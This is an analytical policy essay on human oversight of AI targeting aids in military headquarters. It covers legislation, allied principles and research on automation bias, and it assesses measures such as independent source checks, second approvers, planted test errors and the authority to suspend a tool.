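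Allied rules use similar wording. Britain's JSP 936 calls for "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles, revised in 2024, call for appropriate judgment and care and for clear human responsibility. Both cover AI in general, so they apply to targeting aids. Australia's policy of March 2026 requires that military AI be lawful, follow values-based principles and have proportionate controls. The Cove points out that the policy does not yet set a standard that a commander could apply to an AI recommendation.

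Vague wording can be defended because an air defence crew with seconds to act and a planning staff with six weeks need different amounts of review, and one fixed rule would suit neither. An article in The Cove suggests instead a table that sorts decisions by five phases of targeting, three speeds and three roles for the AI, from supporting a decision to carrying it out. Each of the 45 combinations would have its own standard, but the article does not specify any of these standards.

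### Bills and talks

S. 3952, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), concerns civilian standards and research and has no section on military oversight. It would give a centre for AI testing a basis in law, and the centre's voluntary methods might eventually help military testers.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on 2 June. The bill would class AI that recommends targets for lethal operations as "high-consequence". An official at least as senior as an under secretary, or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, would have to approve such a system in writing before operational use. Before then, the department would have to test it realistically, document its known failure modes, prepare a fallback and arrange to keep logs.

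Every such application would also need an identified human decision-maker, or a chain of them, with training on its failure modes, access to the basis for its recommendations as far as technically feasible, and the "practical ability" to pause it. A commander who could not run the headquarters without the tool would have the authority to pause it but not the practical ability. However, these rights go to the decision-maker, who will often be several ranks above the analyst, and the words "as appropriate to the application" would let the department drop some of these requirements.

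The bill is still a proposal, as is the Senate's defence bill, which the Armed Services Committee approved on 10 June. The Senate bill contains some AI provisions that Gillibrand is behind. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, it would require commanders to keep ultimate human responsibility. NOTUS noted that the bill does not say what appropriate human judgment would look like.

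In June 2026, states held informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva under UN General Assembly resolution 80/58. Human Rights Watch asked them to develop common practices for testing, audits and reviews after strikes, and to keep the speed and scale of these systems within the mental capacity of the people who use them. The exchanges are not binding, but the request about capacity could be turned into a numerical limit that a headquarters has to respect, whereas a standard such as "appropriate" could not.

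### A source the machine did not use

The Australian Army article proposes five procedures that units could adopt now: a second approver, a spoken confirmation, flags for doubtful data, a script for the legal officer and a review after each AI-assisted strike. They are meant to prompt units to write their own procedures and are not doctrine. The article reports no trial of any of them. The list does not include two other measures, a check against an independent source and the authority to suspend the tool.

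In an independent check, the analyst consults information the software did not use before forwarding a nomination, so that she does not repeat its mistakes. This procedure is the most likely to have saved the school in Minab.

Checking nominations this way also takes more staff time than any other measure. At half an hour each, checking all 1,000 nominations in the earlier example would take 500 hours, and the twenty reviewers have 240 hours in total. A headquarters could instead check the 60 nominations that show signs of civilian use and 50 chosen at random from the rest. This would take 55 hours and reduce the time for the ordinary review of each nomination from 14.4 minutes to about 11.

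The 50 random checks each day can find a building that has changed without any outward sign. They also help the headquarters measure the accuracy of its list. After six days it would have checked 300 entries, and if none had been wrong, it could estimate that fewer than about 1 in 100 unflagged entries were wrong.

No one has published a trial of such checks in a targeting headquarters. The evidence comes from cases where nobody made one in time, including Belgrade and Minab, and it is fairly strong because in both cases a source outside the database had the correct information. The outside source can also be wrong. If an enemy learns that a clinic on a public map delays an attack, it will start labelling barracks as clinics on public maps. A conflict between sources should therefore pause the nomination until someone gets a new image, not cancel it.

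### A second approver

The Cove would require a second authority for nominations above a threshold, for example those with a high estimate of civilian harm or a recommendation from an ally's system. The unit would set that person's rank and the longest permitted delay. If 100 of the 1,000 nominations crossed the threshold and each took 15 minutes, the rule would add 25 hours of work, about two officers' shifts.

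Adding a second person should catch slips and lapses of attention, but the evidence is discouraging. In a simulated flying experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to follow a wrong automated instruction or miss a problem that the automation had not flagged.

A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening had more encouraging results. Ordinarily, two radiologists read every scan. In the trial, which covered about 80,000 women by its 2023 interim report, software scored each scan's risk and sent only the highest-risk scans to two readers. The AI arm found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.1 with ordinary screening, and its radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings. So a machine's risk score can direct scarce reviewers well. But a targeting staff often lacks both the direct evidence that a scan gives radiologists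 and the later confirmation that biopsies provide.

Choosing the threshold is harder. An estimate of civilian harm depends on what people believe the building is. The database listed Minab as a military site, so the estimate might well have been low, in which case no second approver would have seen the target. The trigger for a second approval should include facts that do not depend on the label, such as the age of the database entry or a school on a public map within 100 metres. The second approver should also record a judgment before seeing the first approver's.

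### Saying it aloud, flagging it and asking the lawyer

The three least demanding proposals take only seconds at the moment of decision. In one of them, the spoken confirmation, the operator states the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's identifier and any flag on its data, and the commander acknowledges each one by name. This would catch a staff using the wrong version of the model or a commander who had missed a warning, but not a wrong recommendation with a high confidence score. The Air Force's experimental target-recognition program reported high confidence even when it was mostly wrong, and hearing a high score read aloud might make a commander trust it more.

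The best comparison is surgery, where many operating teams now confirm the patient, the site and the procedure aloud. A 2009 study of eight hospitals around the world found that the death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent after the hospitals introduced a checklist of this kind. A 2014 study of 101 hospitals in Ontario found no significant drop in deaths after the province adopted checklists widely. Surgeons there had been told to use the checklists, and perhaps some ticked the boxes without doing the checks.

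The flags in The Cove mark a recommendation when its model was trained on data of unknown origin, was supplied by a partner or was recently updated. A flag would not stop the strike, but it would require more documentation and could trigger a later review. If the Pentagon does deliver new models within 30 days of release, the "recently updated" flag could always be on, and people would stop noticing it. The flags also concern how the model learned, while the fault at Minab was in the target's record, so a unit that copied the proposal exactly would have missed it. Each supporting report needs a label showing where it came from, which would also reveal when four reports repeat one source.

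The most useful of the five questions in the legal officer's script is whether the target is lawful based on the verification the unit holds "independent of the AI". In the article's fictional strike, the lawyer has thirty seconds, or six per question, which is too short to verify a building. The question can therefore only reveal that nobody verified it earlier, which is valuable if the strike can wait. Another question is what the commander would want to know with ten more seconds. It gives a junior lawyer a chance to raise a doubt he might otherwise keep to himself. No study appears to have tested such a script.

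### Records and the authority to stop

A log can reveal a pattern of errors, for example that one version keeps mistaking greenhouses for vehicle sheds, but it cannot protect people from the current strike. Under the Australian proposal, each review would record the model, its confidence, the checks that people made and any flag, and a higher formation would then combine the results. The software can fill in most of this, so the extra work comes afterwards, perhaps half an hour for each strike reviewed.

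Reviewing past decisions generally improves performance. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) pooled 46 samples and estimated the gain from debriefs at about a quarter. But most of those teams could find out how they had done, whereas after a strike it may be impossible to visit the site. If only a scandal triggers a review, the staff will study their worst errors and none of the ordinary ones. Reviewing a random sample of strikes would correct for that. Reviewing a sample of rejected nominations as well would help the staff learn which real launchers they decided not to attack.

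The authority to suspend a tool is needed when the whole tool fails. If a new version starts to misplace buildings by 200 metres, someone has to be able to turn it off within minutes rather than review entries one at a time. *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Trump's June memorandum bars companies from disabling models that the government has deployed, so that person will have to be in the armed forces.

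On a firing range, anyone of any rank who sees something dangerous may call a ceasefire, and everyone stops. A headquarters at war cannot work quite like that, because a mistaken halt could leave troops without support, but it could let any user put one entry or one type of target on hold and let a watch officer suspend the whole tool. If the staff have rehearsed an alternative, they will work more slowly while the tool is suspended. Otherwise they will be unable to work, and the watch officer will hesitate to suspend it. The U.S. Senate bill would require fallback procedures before deployment, but would not require anyone to practise them.

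### What trials of human-machine teams measured

Since 2025 the US Air Force has run experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which battle managers work with software that companies write and adjust on the spot. In the second experiment, in summer 2025, they matched aircraft and weapons to targets. The Air Force said that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone, with a similar error rate. In an hour it produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems, or some 300 for each. No commander will read 300 options, so in practice the software's ranking determines which ones anybody considers.

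Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force gave a more cautious account that September. He said people took about 16 minutes to develop three courses of action and the machine was far quicker, but some of its options were unworkable. The errors were subtle, such as proposing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. A reviewer can easily miss such an error when the rest of the plan looks professional.

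The third experiment, later in 2025, gave better results. The best tool produced options in under a minute, and 97 percent of them were valid. People working without it took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options were valid. That gap is large even allowing for the fact that the comparison is between the best of several tools and people in general. The low human score suggests that the problems were hard or the scoring was strict.

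The experiments tested how to attack targets that had already been chosen, so a tool could score 97 percent while planning an attack on a school. The results also cover only what the software produced, so they don't show how often the battle managers spotted the invalid 3 percent, which oversight depends on. The experiments do support using such tools to save time on pairing weapons with targets, and a commander could spend that time on vetting.

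*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested different ways of giving people AI advice. In an online experiment, 199 people made decisions about food with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to ask for it, and some had to wait for it. These groups followed wrong advice less often than people who got the advice at once with an explanation, but they liked their designs least.

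For the analyst, this could mean writing down what she sees in each image before the yellow box appears. At a minute per image, this would take about 17 of the 240 hours. It helps less when only the software could have found the object, and it cannot help if the image itself is misleading.

### What the Patriot crews had learned

The US Army learned from its Patriot air defence system that a human operator may not be much of a check. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. The first was a British Tornado, on 23 March 2003. An American F-16 pilot later fired at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to him, but nobody was hurt. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed the second aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18, and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

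British investigators of the Tornado's loss found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that crews had learned to trust the software and that the system had run largely automatically. This approach made sense for a heavy missile attack, but in this war coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while the Patriots engaged nine missiles, so almost everything the crews saw in the sky was friendly.

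The Army asked John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot automation since its early years, to find out what had gone wrong. He blamed two decisions made long before the war. Engineers had automated whatever they could without considering what work that left for people, and instructors had taught the remaining work as fixed drills. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argued that people are bad at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right and stepping in when it is wrong. In his view, a system with an undertrained crew is in effect fully automatic.

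Hawley wanted crews to spend much longer training on ambiguous situations, so that they understood how the system classified a track and when it was likely to be wrong. He was still arguing for this in 2017, partly because the Army moves people to new jobs about as soon as they become good at their old ones. This training takes more time than a briefing, and it may not be enough. If people are bad at monitoring, some of the work has to be redesigned so that they do more than monitor.

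An analyst using Maven has more than a minute to decide and is not facing incoming missiles, so in those respects her job is easier than a Patriot crew's. It is harder in that she may never find out she forwarded a clinic as a target, whereas a Patriot crew learned the same day that it had shot down a friendly aircraft.

### Practising on a tool that fails

An experiment supports letting people see the tool make mistakes during training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated control system with software that diagnosed faults. Everyone was told that the software could make mistakes, and half also saw it give a few wrong diagnoses during training. That half checked more of the evidence afterwards, although the training did not remove the risk of over-reliance. A notice that output may be wrong gives personnel only the kind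 of warning that both groups received.

The flying experiment by Skitka and colleagues also tested a lesson about automation bias. People who had the lesson were less likely to follow wrong instructions from the automation, but they were no better at noticing a problem it had missed. Some CENTCOM staff seem to have made this second kind of error before Minab.

Oversight is difficult partly because errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2005 that people searching images for a tool among other objects missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when 1 in 100 did. Airport security has long addressed this by inserting images of fictitious weapons into real X-ray scans and immediately telling screeners whether they spotted them.

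The false nominations that a headquarters could plant to measure its detection rate would train its reviewers in the same way. If two of the analyst's forty entries were false, reviewing them would take 24 minutes of an eight-hour shift, or 5 percent. She would see mistakes more often and get feedback that she rarely gets from real work. The software must withdraw a false entry as soon as someone accepts it, before it reaches anyone who could order a strike. The planted errors also need to vary, and to include missing boxes as well as wrong labels, or she will learn to find only the kinds the trainers thought of. If commanders punish people for their scores, the staff will soon find ways to recognise the planted entries.

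### Keeping the old skill

Reviewers also need to remain able to do the job themselves. In the study of endoscopists that national security lawyers have cited, doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent of those done without AI afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

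A study of airline pilots suggests which skills fade first. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. The pilots' manual flying skills held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed. By analogy, an analyst who has used Maven for three years might still recognise a launcher but have lost the habit of asking where a report came from, and so be less likely to catch a bad database entry.

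The obvious remedy is regular practice without the tool. Practicing for one shift in twenty would take up 5 percent of a staff's time and, on live cases, would allow some errors that the software would have prevented, so archived cases are better for practice. The US Naval Academy went back to teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, years after dropping it, because officers worried about losing satellite signals. Hegseth's warning about funding for exercises without AI discourages such practice.

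### What users learn now

The U.S. Marine Corps' January message on GenAI.mil warns that the tools may produce inaccurate, biased or incomplete information. For training, it points to a page of self-help resources, and it refers questions about how the platform works to a help desk. When the platform opened, the department offered free training to all its staff and said the sessions would build confidence in using AI. That is a sensible goal for people who are afraid of the software, but people who already trust it too much need training that makes them less confident in it.

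Public accounts of Maven training mostly describe where personnel learn to use it, such as the Army's core course for mid-career officers. They do not describe instructors showing a class a plausible but wrong target nomination. Units may well do this in classified training, and the best Maven instructors probably do. A proposal in The Cove would teach Australian officers a module on AI-derived targeting at entry and again at staff college, though it describes professional education as the slowest part of the system to change. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to cover AI in its annual cybersecurity training, but that requirement is more about attacks on AI systems than the systems' own mistakes.

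### What still works when users cannot opt out

An order to use a decision aid removes a safeguard, because users who distrust the tool can no longer stop using it. Their distrust has no effect unless they can act on it in another way. The measures that depend least on users' willingness to object are random checks against another source, planted errors, and having users record their own judgment before they see the aid's label. The software or the schedule imposes these measures on everyone, so no user has to explain to a commander why she wanted them.

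A hold button also works if people use it routinely. When twenty people on a shift each hold two entries, nobody stands out, but if only one person ever uses the button, others will treat her as a problem. A headquarters could require a minimum number of holds, but people would then hold harmless entries to meet the quota. Publishing the holds that turned out to be right seems a better way to encourage people to use the button.

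Compulsion weakens the spoken confirmation, the flags and the lawyer's questions most, because staff under pressure can go through all of them without thinking. These procedures are worth having when the commander wants the answers. Compulsion can also weaken the second approver's check if the same commander writes both approvers' evaluations.

Oversight also depends on what superiors measure. In another experiment from 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that people relied less blindly on automation when they had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. An analyst whose commander asks each morning only whether the queue is empty has to answer for speed, and she would probably work more carefully under the same order if the commander asked how many of the planted errors she caught.

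These measures take time, and the officer who orders the use of the tool, not the reviewer, controls how much time is available. That officer could limit nominations to the number the staff can review. If a proper review takes at least 20 minutes, twenty reviewers on 12-hour shifts can handle at most 720 nominations a day. If the software proposes 1,000, the other 280 wait until the next day, unless one of the targets is about to fire.
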